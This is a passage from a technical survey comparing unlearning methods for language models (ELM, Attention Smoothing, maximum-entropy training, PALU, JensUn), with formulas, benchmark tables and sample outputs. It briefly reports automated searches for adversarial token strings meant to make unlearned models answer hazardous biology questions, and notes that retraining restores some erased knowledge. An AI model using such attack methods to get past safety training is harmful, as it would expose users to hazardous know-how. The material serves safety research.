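The original model can provide all three quantities. It processes the text once without an added context, once after the novice sentence and once after the expert sentence, and the formula combines its predictions for each next token. Eldan and Russinovich had to train a reinforced model to identify which words depended on the novels, whereas ELM gets a similar contrast from two short prompts. The novice context is optional and can be replaced with a different expertise, such as "expert in biology". The approach adapts classifier-free guidance, a technique for steering image generators.

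The table works through an invented example with three possible next tokens.

| Token | Original | Novice | Expert | Novice ÷ expert | Target at η = 1 | Target at η = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.14 | almost 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.33 | 0.62 | almost 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 0.25 | almost 1 |

At η = 1 the target looks sensible because token A, the expert's choice, becomes unlikely and the model would usually write B, as a novice would. But Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500. C becomes more likely than B once η exceeds about 6, and at 500 it is about $10^{39}$ times as likely as B, although the original model gave C the lowest probability of the three.

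This may be why training on the target alone can garble a model's output. The original probability P(x) reflects what fits the sentence, but it enters the formula only once, while the ratio is raised to the 500th power. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the highest ratio could easily belong to a word fragment that makes no sense in context. A token with an original probability of one in a million and a ratio of 4.2 would get a higher target probability than even C. This explanation depends on the released code using η as a plain exponent, as the published formula does. Smaller values of η also removed less of the knowledge, so lowering it isn't a simple remedy.

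### The three losses

ELM trains the model, $\pi_\theta$, on a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ELM}} = {}& \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\text{CE}(P^*, \pi_\theta)\right] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\text{CE}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_\theta)\right]\\ & + \lambda_3\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[\text{CE}(P^*, \pi_\theta)\right]\end{aligned}$$

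CE is the cross-entropy, $\text{CE}(p,q) = -\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$, which is lowest when the model's probabilities q match the target p. The first term, the erase loss, trains the model to predict the next token as $P^*$ does on passages from the forget set. The second, the retain loss, keeps its predictions on other text close to the original model's. The retain loss differs from retain-KL only by a constant, so the two train the model identically.

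Neither term covers what the model does once it starts writing an answer of its own. The erase loss changes its predictions on passages written by experts, but after a few novice-like words the model is continuing a kind of text that it never saw in training. The third term, the fluency loss, supplies examples of such text. Gandikota and colleagues generate them as follows:

1. Take a prompt from the forget set.
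2. Add a sentence that calls the subject harmful and proposes to "change the topic to something more fun and interesting", in one of several paraphrases.
3. Have the original model continue from there, choosing its tokens according to the altered distribution.
4. Pass the whole sequence through the model being trained, but count only the newly generated tokens toward the loss.

The last step keeps the model from learning to write the hazardous prompt itself. The generated text comes from the same kind of formula as the erase target, so it should also be garbled if η is literally 500. Either the code uses a weaker version of the formula at this step, or the inserted sentence steers the original model strongly enough to keep its text readable.

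The inserted sentence fits poorly with the goal of seamlessness. On their project page, Gandikota and colleagues say that a seamless model should act as if it had never heard of the erased concept. A model that had never heard of a virus would not call it harmful or ask to talk about something else. The researchers describe the change of topic as configurable, so a developer could write a different sentence, but they tested ELM with this one.

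Training changes only a small part of the network. Gandikota and colleagues use low-rank adapters, which leave each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

With a rank of 4, B has four columns and A has four rows. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, training then adjusts 32,768 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The adapters go into layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B because earlier research had traced factual knowledge to the early and middle layers, and the paper's own trials confirmed that editing there erased more. Higher ranks brought no clear benefit. Retraining all the weights in these layers instead lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions slightly further, from 29.7% to 25.4%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.6% to 45.2%.

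### What each loss contributes

For the main tests, the forget set contained 5,000 passages on biology and 1,000 on cybersecurity, each at most 700 characters long. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, including versions of ELM with one loss removed or replaced. Lower accuracy is better in the two WMDP columns. GPT-4o graded the chat answers in MT-Bench from 1 to 10.

| Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | R-PPL |
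|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 7.2 | 24.8 |
| ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| Without the fluency loss | 27.6% | 26.4% | 55.7% | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| Without the erase loss | 64.8% | 42.7% | 58.0% | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Without the retain loss | 24.3% | 25.8% | 23.6% | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| Random erase target | 57.9% | 28.7% | 57.8% | 7.0 | 10.9 |
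| Wikipedia text as fluency examples | 29.8% | 30.0% | 56.6% | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Both replacements | 51.3% | 30.6% | 58.4% | 6.7 | 9.5 |

ELM and RMU removed about the same amount of hazardous knowledge, and RMU kept slightly more general ability. They differed much more in reverse perplexity, where ELM's score was less than half of RMU's but still nearly twice the original model's. RepNoise, a third method that combines gradient ascent with training the model's activations to resemble random noise, had a reverse perplexity of 25.0.

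The fluency loss accounts for ELM's advantage. Without it, R-PPL rose to 29.8, worse than RMU's score, and the model wrote gibberish about the erased subjects. Training without the erase loss produced the most predictable text in the table but removed almost none of the targeted knowledge. Mekala and colleagues had found the same pattern on TOFU, where training toward substitute answers alone left the old knowledge in place.

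The last three rows show why R-PPL should be read with care. Gandikota and colleagues published a sample from each version, answering a question about how the genomes of two virus families affect vaccine development. The version with both replacements produced "crefactor, 2 crefactor, 3 crefactor" and kept counting, yet its average R-PPL was better than ELM's. The version with a random erase target produced broken markup and then a garbled form of the question, and its average equaled ELM's. The version with Wikipedia text as the fluency examples produced a refusal to discuss abortion. ELM's reply included "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and a comment that the subject sounded too dangerous to pursue. These are single samples, but they suggest that ELM's replies are better than the scores alone would show.

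### The price of fluency, and when it isn't needed

A larger weight on the fluency loss can weaken forgetting. When Gandikota and colleagues raised the weight λ₃ from 0 to 1 on Llama-3-8B, R-PPL fell from 22.3 to 7.9, but accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 28% to 37%. Most of the fluency gain came by a weight of 0.5, where R-PPL was 8.3 and biology accuracy was 34%. MMLU stayed at 61% or 62% throughout, so the larger weight made forgetting less complete but didn't reduce general ability.

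Weights above 1 didn't help. R-PPL went back up to 12.0 at a weight of 1.5 and was 11.6 at 2. Some of this may be noise, because R-PPL also went from 12.5 to 7.9 to 9.8 over successive settings of the erase loss's weight.

Two larger models did not need the fluency loss. After unlearning, Qwen2.5-32B had an R-PPL of 4.8 with the loss and 5.1 without it. For Llama-3-70B, leaving it out improved the score from 4.8 to 4.3. Unlearning also removed slightly more biology knowledge from both models without the loss. Their original scores were 3.2 and 2.8, respectively, so unlearning still made their text less predictable, but neither model collapsed as Zephyr-7B did.

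That result complicates the explanation based on η. If an exponent of 500 always selected senseless tokens, the larger models should have broken down too. Perhaps the tokens a larger model scores as most typical of a novice also fit the sentence better, or the model continues more coherently after a strange word. Gandikota and colleagues report the difference but don't explain it.

ELM's advantage over RMU in fluency was also not universal, as results on three other models show.

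| Model | Biology accuracy: original | RMU | ELM | R-PPL: original | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67.6% | 33.5% | 28.7% | 10.5 | 29.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2% | 49.4% | 33.3% | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3% | 46.2% | 32.2% | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.4 |

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU's output was more predictable than the original model's, while ELM's R-PPL was double the original. But RMU had erased far less. A model that still answers 46% of the biology questions correctly can write about biology in normal sentences, so RMU's low R-PPL doesn't show that it preserves fluency better when it removes knowledge. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, ELM's R-PPL also fell to half the original, so its output there may be as repetitive as RMU's probably was.

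RMU may have been at a disadvantage in these comparisons. Gandikota and colleagues used the model released by RMU's designers for Zephyr-7B, but for the other models they chose RMU's settings themselves from a fairly small range. On Mistral-7B, their version of RMU cut MMLU accuracy from 59.7% to 27.1%, close to guessing, which suggests poor settings more than a fault in the method.

The models' activations may explain the difference on Zephyr-7B, where the comparison is fairest. Text about the erased subjects produced activations of unusual size in the early layers of both unlearned models. The size returned to normal by the middle layers of the ELM model but stayed abnormal through all the remaining layers of the RMU model. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that this disturbance in the late layers damages RMU's writing. The measurement is consistent with that explanation, but they did not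 test whether correcting the late layers would restore fluency.

### What ELM writes

The sample replies are mostly grammatical but wander off topic. One question was about the role that a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus, a common herpesvirus, plays in cancer. The reply soon changed the subject, with "Ew. Let's turn our attention to something more fun and carefree", to computer viruses, television and the release date of the video game Duke Nukem Forever. The reply also included the claim that the Epstein–Barr virus had mutated into a form of computer virus.

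When asked about a pathogen that forms abscesses, the model wrote a first-person story about herpes, alcoholism and debt. It answered a question about cloned viral DNA with a long list of famous quotations with doubtful attributions. When asked about hacking software, it wrote that it was a hopeless programmer and that its husband thought it needed therapy.

Gandikota and colleagues concede that the generated text "sometimes lacks semantic coherence" and suspect that their method changes the probabilities too aggressively in some cases. The replies contain no expertise, and few readers would believe them, so they are less likely to mislead than a substitute answer that names the wrong birthplace. But they are little help to a student with a harmless question. They also make it obvious that something has happened to the model, which seamlessness was supposed to prevent.

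Replies on other subjects look normal. The edited model gave a good chocolate cake recipe and sensible advice on teaching a biology class. It named both moons of Mars but put Phobos 9,376 miles from the planet, while the original model had correctly given about the same number in kilometers. That single error is little evidence of wider damage, but ELM did somewhat lower accuracy on harmless subjects close to the erased ones, as did RMU. Gandikota and colleagues list this as one of the method's limitations.

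Robustness was tested with automated searches for a string of 20 tokens that would make the model answer a hazardous question. The searches found such a string for the original model within 200 steps but found none for the ELM model after more than 5,000. A second, faster attack on the ELM model also failed. One of the strings did change the ELM model's reply to a question about influenza, from a request for a less scientific topic to an advertisement for an essay-writing service. RMU's reply under the same kind of attack consisted of word fragments and asterisks.

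Other tests of innocence were favorable but less conclusive. ELM removed more knowledge of Harry Potter than the 2023 method did, and probes detected little hazardous knowledge in the model's activations, but retraining on the forget set restored some of that knowledge.

### Attention Smoothing: blurring the model's focus

ELM needs a description of the unwanted expertise, which is easy to write for bioweapons but harder for a list of private facts. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also train a model toward an altered version of its own predictions, but they produce that version by changing the network's internal computation instead of the prompt.

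Language models combine information from different parts of a text through attention. At each position, an attention head scores the tokens so far for relevance, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and passes on a weighted average of what those tokens contain. Zare Zade and colleagues divide the scores by a temperature τ before the conversion:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

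Here $s_i$ is the score of token i and $a_i$ is its weight. At τ = 1 the model works as usual, and higher values spread the weights more evenly. If three earlier tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their normal weights are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At τ = 2.3, the value used for TOFU, they become 63%, 26% and 11%. The same token still gets the most weight, but the head's output includes much more from the others.

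Raising the temperature in every layer of the original model produces a frozen teacher, $\pi_\tau$. The model being trained starts as a normal copy and learns to match the teacher on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\tau \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)\right]$$

ASU stands for Attention Smoothing Unlearning. The loss reaches zero when the two models agree, so training has an endpoint, as it does in UNDIAL. A retain loss, either the ordinary training loss or retain-KL, helps preserve the model's behavior on other text. After training, the model runs at its normal temperature.

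The method depends on facts being easier to disrupt than grammar. A model has to pick out an invented writer's name among the earlier words to complete a sentence about the writer's birthplace, but it needs only a rough representation of the sentence to supply "is" or "the". Zare Zade and colleagues tested this on TOFU by having GPT-4o mark the words in each answer that carry the facts. As they raised the temperature, the probability of the correct factual words fell much faster than that of the other words.

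The paper also offers a proof that some range of temperatures removes the facts and preserves fluency. The proof shows forgetting above one temperature and fluency below another. These ranges overlap only if the first temperature is no higher than the second, which is assumed without proof.

They find the range for τ by trial. Above τ = 4 the teacher almost always produced gibberish, and values between 2 and 3 usually worked. On TOFU, with 5% of the authors to be forgotten, results changed little between τ = 2.0 and 2.8. Smoothing only layers 6 to 8 worked nearly as well as smoothing all of them, which is consistent with ELM's success with layers 4 to 7.

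### How fluent Attention Smoothing is

Zare Zade and colleagues measured fluency with token entropy, which falls when an answer is repetitive. The table gives the results on forget prompts for Llama-2-7B after it was trained to forget 1% or 10% of TOFU's fictional authors. The "still correct" columns show how often a separate language model judged that an answer implied the true one. ASU, gradient ascent and NPO all used ordinary retain training.

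| Method | Token entropy, 1% | Still correct, 1% | Token entropy, 10% | Still correct, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 92.3 | 30.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| NPO | 92.0 | 30.0% | 54.4 | 10.7% |
| Refusal relabeling, answer preservation | 99.4 | 0.0% | 97.8 | 1.7% |
| ASU | 73.0 | 0.0% | 79.3 | 8.3% |

On the larger forget set, ASU produced much less repetition than NPO and leaked slightly fewer answers. On the smaller one, it had the lowest token entropy of the four methods, so some of its answers were probably repetitive. Gradient ascent and NPO scored well there partly because their models had forgotten less, much as RMU's had on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals score near 100 because a short sentence has little room for repetition. Token entropy doesn't measure whether an answer makes sense, and the paper reports no coherence ratings from people or a language model.

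The published samples support the claim of fluency. In one sample, the question is which notable author was born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on February 7, 1952. The answer in TOFU is Nikolai Abilov. The model trained with gradient ascent repeated the word "full", and one trained with NPO garbled a name and then rambled about it. The ASU model restated the question as a complete sentence and named "the celebrated author Yevgeny Grinch".

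No such author exists in the data. With its attention blurred, the teacher still predicts a name in that position but can't retrieve the right one, so the student learns to supply another. The user receives a false answer, as believable as those AltPO produces, although nobody wrote it for training. ELM's novice target and change-of-topic sentence steer the model away from the question, whereas nothing in ASU discourages an invented answer.

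ASU damages retained knowledge more than its overall utility score indicates. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, ASU scored 76.8 on overall utility, slightly above the 75.7 for refusal relabeling with answer preservation. But only 70% of ASU's answers about the retained authors implied the correct answer, compared with 92% for the refusal method. The overall score doesn't reflect this gap because it also covers real authors and general facts, where ASU raised the probability of correct answers. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, the two methods were almost equal on this measure, at 59% and 60%.

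In a test of unlearning facts about real people with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ASU with retain-KL kept most of the model's knowledge of similar people. Utility was 55.8, down from 61.4 before unlearning, while NPO with the same retain loss reduced it to 27.3. ASU also lowered accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems from 75.5% to 68.8%, and to 63.9% when ordinary retain training replaced retain-KL.

Because ASU doesn't need questions, it also works on running text. On the Harry Potter books in *MUSE*, the version with retain-KL reduced the score for word-for-word recitation from 99.7 to 5.3. The score for questions about the books fell from 47.1 to 28.6, close to the retrained model's 30.3. The score for material the model should have kept also fell, from 69.1 to 62.5.

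For WMDP, Zare Zade and colleagues changed ASU's loss so that the student matches the teacher's activations at layer 7 instead of its predictions. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell to 32.1% on biology and 31.7% on cybersecurity, with MMLU at 57.5%. RMU removed slightly more of the hazardous knowledge and left MMLU at 57.0%. In the same tests, an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B scored 57.7% on MMLU after RMU. Gandikota and colleagues recorded only 27.1% for RMU on Mistral-7B, and the gap strengthens the suspicion that they chose poor settings for it. The WMDP tests of ASU were all multiple-choice, so they provide no evidence on whether models write more readable text about hazardous subjects after ASU than after ELM.

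A developer who doesn't want invented authors in the model's answers can combine ASU with refusal training. On TOFU with 10% of the authors to forget, adding refusal relabeling and answer preservation raised ASU's combined forgetting score from 78.7 to 86.9 and its utility from 73.8 to 75.6. Refusal training alone scored 61.3 on forgetting and 74.2 on utility. The combination works only when the forget set consists of questions and answers, so unlike ASU alone, it can't use ordinary documents for training.

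## Suppressing the knowledge and protecting fluency with regularizers

Attention Smoothing uses no prewritten reply, but its blurred teacher still steers the model toward particular words at every position. The fourth approach uses neither a prewritten reply nor a teacher's word choices for forget prompts. One loss suppresses the removed knowledge, and other terms, called regularizers, keep the rest of the model's behavior close to what it was.

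With this approach, the developer doesn't have to write substitute answers, which may be false or contradict one another, or pick refusals, which may spread to questions the model should answer. Yuan and colleagues also argue that the retrained model is a poor target, because nobody can find every passage about a given person in a large language model's vast training text, or predict what a model retrained without those passages would write. On TOFU, where retraining is possible, the retrained model mostly made things up. Yuan and colleagues prefer to use a model with random weights as the target, since it doesn't depend on the data and has no knowledge to reveal.

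### Two ways to hold the rest of the model in place

The regularizer is usually ordinary retain training or retain-KL:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

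Ordinary retain training uses only the probability of the token that comes next in the retain text. Retain-KL compares the new model's probabilities for all tokens, $p$, with the original model's, $q$. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$ is zero when the two models' probabilities match and positive otherwise. Some papers put the original model first, which gives slightly different values but the same minimum.

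Suppose a retain-set sentence continues with "Paris", and the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "France" 0.3 and "town" 0.1 (invented numbers). Ordinary retain training has a loss of −log 0.6, or 0.51, and keeps shifting probability from the other two words to "Paris" until "Paris" reaches 1, although nothing was wrong with the original prediction. Retain-KL is zero, so it doesn't change the model. Now suppose unlearning swaps the probabilities of "France" and "town". The ordinary loss is still 0.51, but retain-KL rises to 0.22 and pushes the two probabilities back toward their original values.

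*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports this difference on 400 retain-set questions that were part of the training data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 52.6% of them correctly before unlearning. After gradient ascent with ordinary retain training, it answered between 58.9% and 84.4% correctly, depending on the weight of the retain loss. The retain loss had evidently taught it new answers. With a retain loss that matches the original model's predictions, as retain-KL does, accuracy was between 48.8% and 50.3%.

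Retain-KL was common by 2024. Yuan and colleagues name it and ordinary retain training as the two most common regularizers and cite the TOFU and NPO papers as examples of their use. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ALTER*, include a version called "KL Min" among their TOFU baselines and credit it to a 2020 paper by Nguyen, Low and Jaillet.

Both losses cover only retain text, so they protect the answers to forget prompts indirectly at best. The same weights produce grammar everywhere, so keeping the phrase "The author was born in" intact for one writer may help preserve it for another. But a model could write normally about every retained subject, with a retain-KL of zero, and still produce nonsense about the forgotten one. Retain-KL also has no effect at the start of training, when the two models are identical, so it resists damage only after the forget loss has begun to cause it.

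The evidence that this indirect protection works is mixed. In the ReLearn experiments, NPO's answers to forget prompts were fluent with retain-KL and broken with ordinary retain training, though the retain-KL model had also forgotten less. *ALTER* reports GPT-4o's fluency ratings for open-ended answers to WMDP questions. Zephyr-7B scored 2.97 before unlearning, 2.95 after NPO with retain-KL and 2.93 after NPO with ordinary retain training. But accuracy on the biology questions fell only slightly, from 64.4% to 64.3% and 63.5% respectively, so both models had forgotten almost nothing and were unlikely to lose fluency.

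### Training toward maximum entropy

A forget loss can also be less destructive than gradient ascent. Yuan and colleagues train the model to behave on forget text as if its weights were random, which means treating every possible next token as equally likely. If the vocabulary has K tokens, this uniform distribution U gives each one a probability of 1/K. Their loss averages the distance from U over the T tokens of each forget-set example:

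$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ME}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_t \,\|\, U\right)\right]$$

Here $P_t$ is the model's set of probabilities for token t. ME stands for maximizing entropy, because the divergence from a uniform distribution simplifies to

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, U) = \sum_v P(v)\log\left(K\,P(v)\right) = \log K - H(P)$$

where $H(P) = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$ is the entropy. Since log K is a constant, lowering the loss is the same as raising the entropy.

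Take a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1:

$$\begin{aligned}
H(P) &= -0.7\log 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1\log 0.1 \approx 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94\\
\log 4 - H(P) &\approx 1.39 - 0.94 = 0.45
\end{aligned}$$

The loss is about 0.45 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. It would be 1.39 nats if the model were certain of one token and zero if it gave each of the four tokens a probability of 0.25.

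Entropy lies between zero and log K, so the loss does too. For Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 10.4. The loss's gradient shrinks as the token probabilities even out and reaches zero when they are equal. Gradient ascent, by contrast, pushes harder on a token's logit as the token becomes less likely. The push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. That factor grows from 0.3 to 0.75 as p falls from 0.7 to 0.25, and it approaches 1 as p approaches zero.

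A bounded loss makes training stable, but this one doesn't lead to readable answers. A model that reached a loss of zero would give "the" the same probability as a Cyrillic letter or a fragment of code, so its output would be random text. Yuan and colleagues accept this. They want the model to avoid anything related to the forget set, and they describe refusals as more user-friendly.

In their samples, two models were asked for memorable book titles by Takashi Nakamura, an invented author. A model with random weights repeated the Portuguese word "depois", and the model trained toward maximum entropy repeated a single Cyrillic letter. The repetition probably arises because the program picks the most likely token at each step, even if it is only slightly more likely than the others.

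Another set of samples tracks the model's answers to one question, about the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, over five epochs on the forget set. After the first epoch, the model still gave the original answer word for word. After the second, it wrote fragments that included "Check out therates", and its later answers mixed Cyrillic letters with punctuation and pieces of English. The answers after the second and third epochs were both gibberish, but the model passed TOFU's forget quality test after the second and failed it after the third. Its score fell from 0.29, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, to about $7 \times 10^{-15}$.

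### How much retained knowledge survives

Maximum entropy did much better than gradient ascent or NPO at preserving other knowledge. The table gives results from the test on real people in which Yuan and colleagues also tried refusal training. Higher is better in every column.

| Forget loss | Retain loss | Utility on neighboring people | Forgetting | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 0.615 | 0.304 | 0.511 | 0.755 |
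| Gradient ascent | Retain-KL | 0.128 | 0.856 | 0.008 | 0.240 |
| Gradient ascent | Ordinary | 0.244 | 0.897 | 0.074 | 0.271 |
| NPO | Retain-KL | 0.155 | 0.700 | 0.000 | 0.671 |
| NPO | Ordinary | 0.214 | 0.676 | 0.000 | 0.693 |
| Maximum entropy | Ordinary | 0.490 | 0.931 | 0.485 | 0.695 |

Neither the utility scores nor the forgetting score measures fluency on forget prompts. The utility scores cover answers about people the model should remember. The forgetting score rises as answers to forget prompts become less similar to the true ones, so random characters would score high. Yuan and colleagues left token entropy, their measure of repetition, out of the forgetting score because methods that don't specify a reply may produce random content.

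On retained subjects, the entropy model scored close to the 0.531 that refusal training reached with its answer-preservation loss, and it kept far more of its TriviaQA score (0.485 against 0.336). It lost some arithmetic ability, but training low-rank adapters instead of all the weights raised its GSM8K score to 0.745, and that version scored 0.458 for utility on neighboring people.

Retain-KL was the weaker regularizer in these tests. On TOFU, too, when the model had to forget 10% of the authors, utility after maximum-entropy unlearning was 0.736 with ordinary retain training and 0.642 with retain-KL. The TOFU model had already learned to reproduce the benchmark's answers exactly, so further training on those answers probably distorted it little.

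The bounded loss also allowed longer training, with ten passes over the forget set doing no more harm to utility on TOFU than five. When Yuan and colleagues removed authors in successive rounds, maximum entropy kept utility stable even after 90% of the authors had been removed. NPO broke down within a few rounds, though each round removed only 1% of the authors. Its reference model in each new round was the damaged model from the round before. Keeping the first model as the reference stabilized NPO, but the developer then has to store a model that still contains the private facts. Maximum entropy with ordinary retain training needs no reference model.

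### Flattening only the likeliest words

Raising the entropy of every token in a forget-set answer damages the grammar along with the facts. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prefix-Aware Localized Unlearning (PALU), which raises entropy only for the words that carry a fact, and only across the most likely candidates for those words.

A language model such as DistilBERT or GPT-4 marks the sensitive spans in each answer, like a name or a date. PALU then acts only on the first few tokens of each span. Zhai and colleagues reason that a model that starts a name differently will rarely return to the original one, so changing the later tokens is unnecessary.

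At each of these starting tokens, PALU takes the K tokens with the highest logits in the original model, where K is now a small number, and pulls all their logits toward the same constant c:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top } K}\left(z_i - c\right)^2$$

Suppose K is 3 and the top three logits are 10 for "Ron", 9 for "Hermione" and 6 for "her". With c = 6, the loss starts at (16 + 9 + 0)/3, or about 8.3, and reaches zero when all three words are equally likely. These words were the original model's top candidates, so any of them has a good chance of fitting the sentence. A lower c also moves probability from these candidates to the rest of the vocabulary, where fewer words fit.

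The remaining words of the answer, such as "The author was born in", get a KL penalty that keeps their predictions as they were in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PALU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{first tokens}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary words}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)\right]$$

This penalty uses the same kind of divergence as retain-KL but applies it inside the forget set, so it directly protects the grammar of sentences about the removed subject. Training also includes a retain loss on other text.

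The table shows results on TOFU after unlearning 5% of the authors. PDU is a 2025 method that maximizes entropy over the full vocabulary. The fluency score comes from Mekala and colleagues.

| Method | Forget quality, Llama-2-7B | Fluency, Llama-2-7B | Forget quality, Llama-3.1-8B | Fluency, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.889 | 1.00 | 0.886 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.04 | 0.233 | 0.27 | 0.801 |
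| NPO | 0.63 | 0.812 | 0.63 | 0.853 |
| PDU | 0.002 | 0.483 | 0.52 | 0.811 |
| PALU | 0.71 | 0.812 | 0.92 | 0.866 |

If this score covers forget prompts, as Mekala and colleagues' ratings did, PALU's answers are much more readable than PDU's on the older model and slightly more readable on the newer one. PALU and NPO have nearly equal fluency scores, so PALU's advantage over NPO is in forgetting. PALU also differs from PDU in its choice of tokens and its extra KL penalty, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of flattening fewer candidates.

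Having to mark sensitive spans makes this approach less appealing. The developer still doesn't have to write a reply, but has to run another model over the private answers to mark the sensitive words.

### Lower entropy and a bounded divergence

High entropy has a drawback when a user can ask the same question many times. If the removed name still has a 1% chance of appearing in any one reply, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 replies is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Flattening only the top few candidates could leave the true word with a chance much higher than 1%, unless c is low enough to suppress them all. A developer could instead lower the entropy so that the model gives nearly the same reply every time, but would then have to decide what that reply should be.

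Singh and colleagues make this choice in their method, JensUn. Their target for a forget prompt is the phrase "No idea", repeated and cut off to match the length of the original answer. JensUn belongs only partly to the fourth position. Its target resembles that of refusal training, but its designers mainly wanted to limit the damage to everything else.

Ordinary training toward "No idea" uses a loss of −log q, where q is the probability of the next target token. This loss has no upper limit and is largest when the target is least likely. JensUn replaces it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

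$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions P and Q never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. On the forget set, P is the prediction of the model being unlearned, and Q gives the target token a probability of 1. On the retain set, Q is the original model's prediction, so the divergence replaces retain-KL.

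Singh and colleagues explain the benefit by calculating how strongly each forget loss pushes on the logits. The total size of the push, summed over all tokens, is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary training:}\quad & 2(1-q)\\
\text{Jensen–Shannon:}\quad & q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}
\end{aligned}$$

When q is 0.001, which is plausible before unlearning, ordinary training pushes with a strength of almost 2 and JensUn with about 0.007. At q = 0.5, the strengths are 1 and 0.27. The retain loss has no effect at the start because the model hasn't changed yet, so ordinary training makes large changes before the retain loss can counteract them. In the JensUn experiment, the quality of the model's general replies dropped early under ordinary training and never recovered. Under JensUn, the forget and retain losses pulled with similar strength throughout, and quality stayed stable.

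This explanation of the harm that refusal training can do differs from that of Mekala and colleagues, who blamed the unfamiliar target. JensUn's target is just as unfamiliar, but it did less damage when the loss moved the model toward it gradually.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical subjects, including the Cod Wars and the Battle of Talas. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model never gave it in reply to any paraphrase of the question, whether or not other questions and answers came first. The last two columns of the table show results on AlpacaEval, a collection of general chatbot instructions. The variety score is the entropy of two- and three-word sequences, which falls when text is repetitive. The win rate compares each reply with the original model's, so 0.50 means equal quality.

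| Method | Forget questions answered | Retain questions answered | Variety | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 60.1% | 637 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 2.0% | 46.8% | 442 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6.0% | 44.8% | 447 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary training toward "No idea" | 1.0% | 51.3% | 600 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 56.0% | 625 | 0.48 |

JensUn also caused little over-refusal. Of 4,000 replies to retain-set questions, 3.4% resembled refusals and another 0.8% repeated pieces of one. The rate varied by subject, from 0.5% for space missions to 9.0% for topics close to the Cod Wars. The side effects were larger on RWKU, where the model had to forget ten public figures. Accuracy on direct questions fell from 78.6% to 6.1% for those people, but also from 60.8% to 42.4% for neighboring knowledge.

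### JensUn in a later comparison

*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, June 2026) gives a less favorable picture. It compares JensUn with the paper's own method, Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), using the same kinds of variety score and win rate, again on AlpacaEval's general instructions. A low score therefore means that unlearning damaged the model's ordinary writing, but the scores don't measure its answers to forget prompts.

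The table covers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TOFU, where the model must forget 10% of the authors, and Phi-3-Mini on RWKU, where it must forget ten people. Forgetting is the percentage drop in the forget-set score under the same strict test with many paraphrases. Here a win rate of 50 means equal quality.

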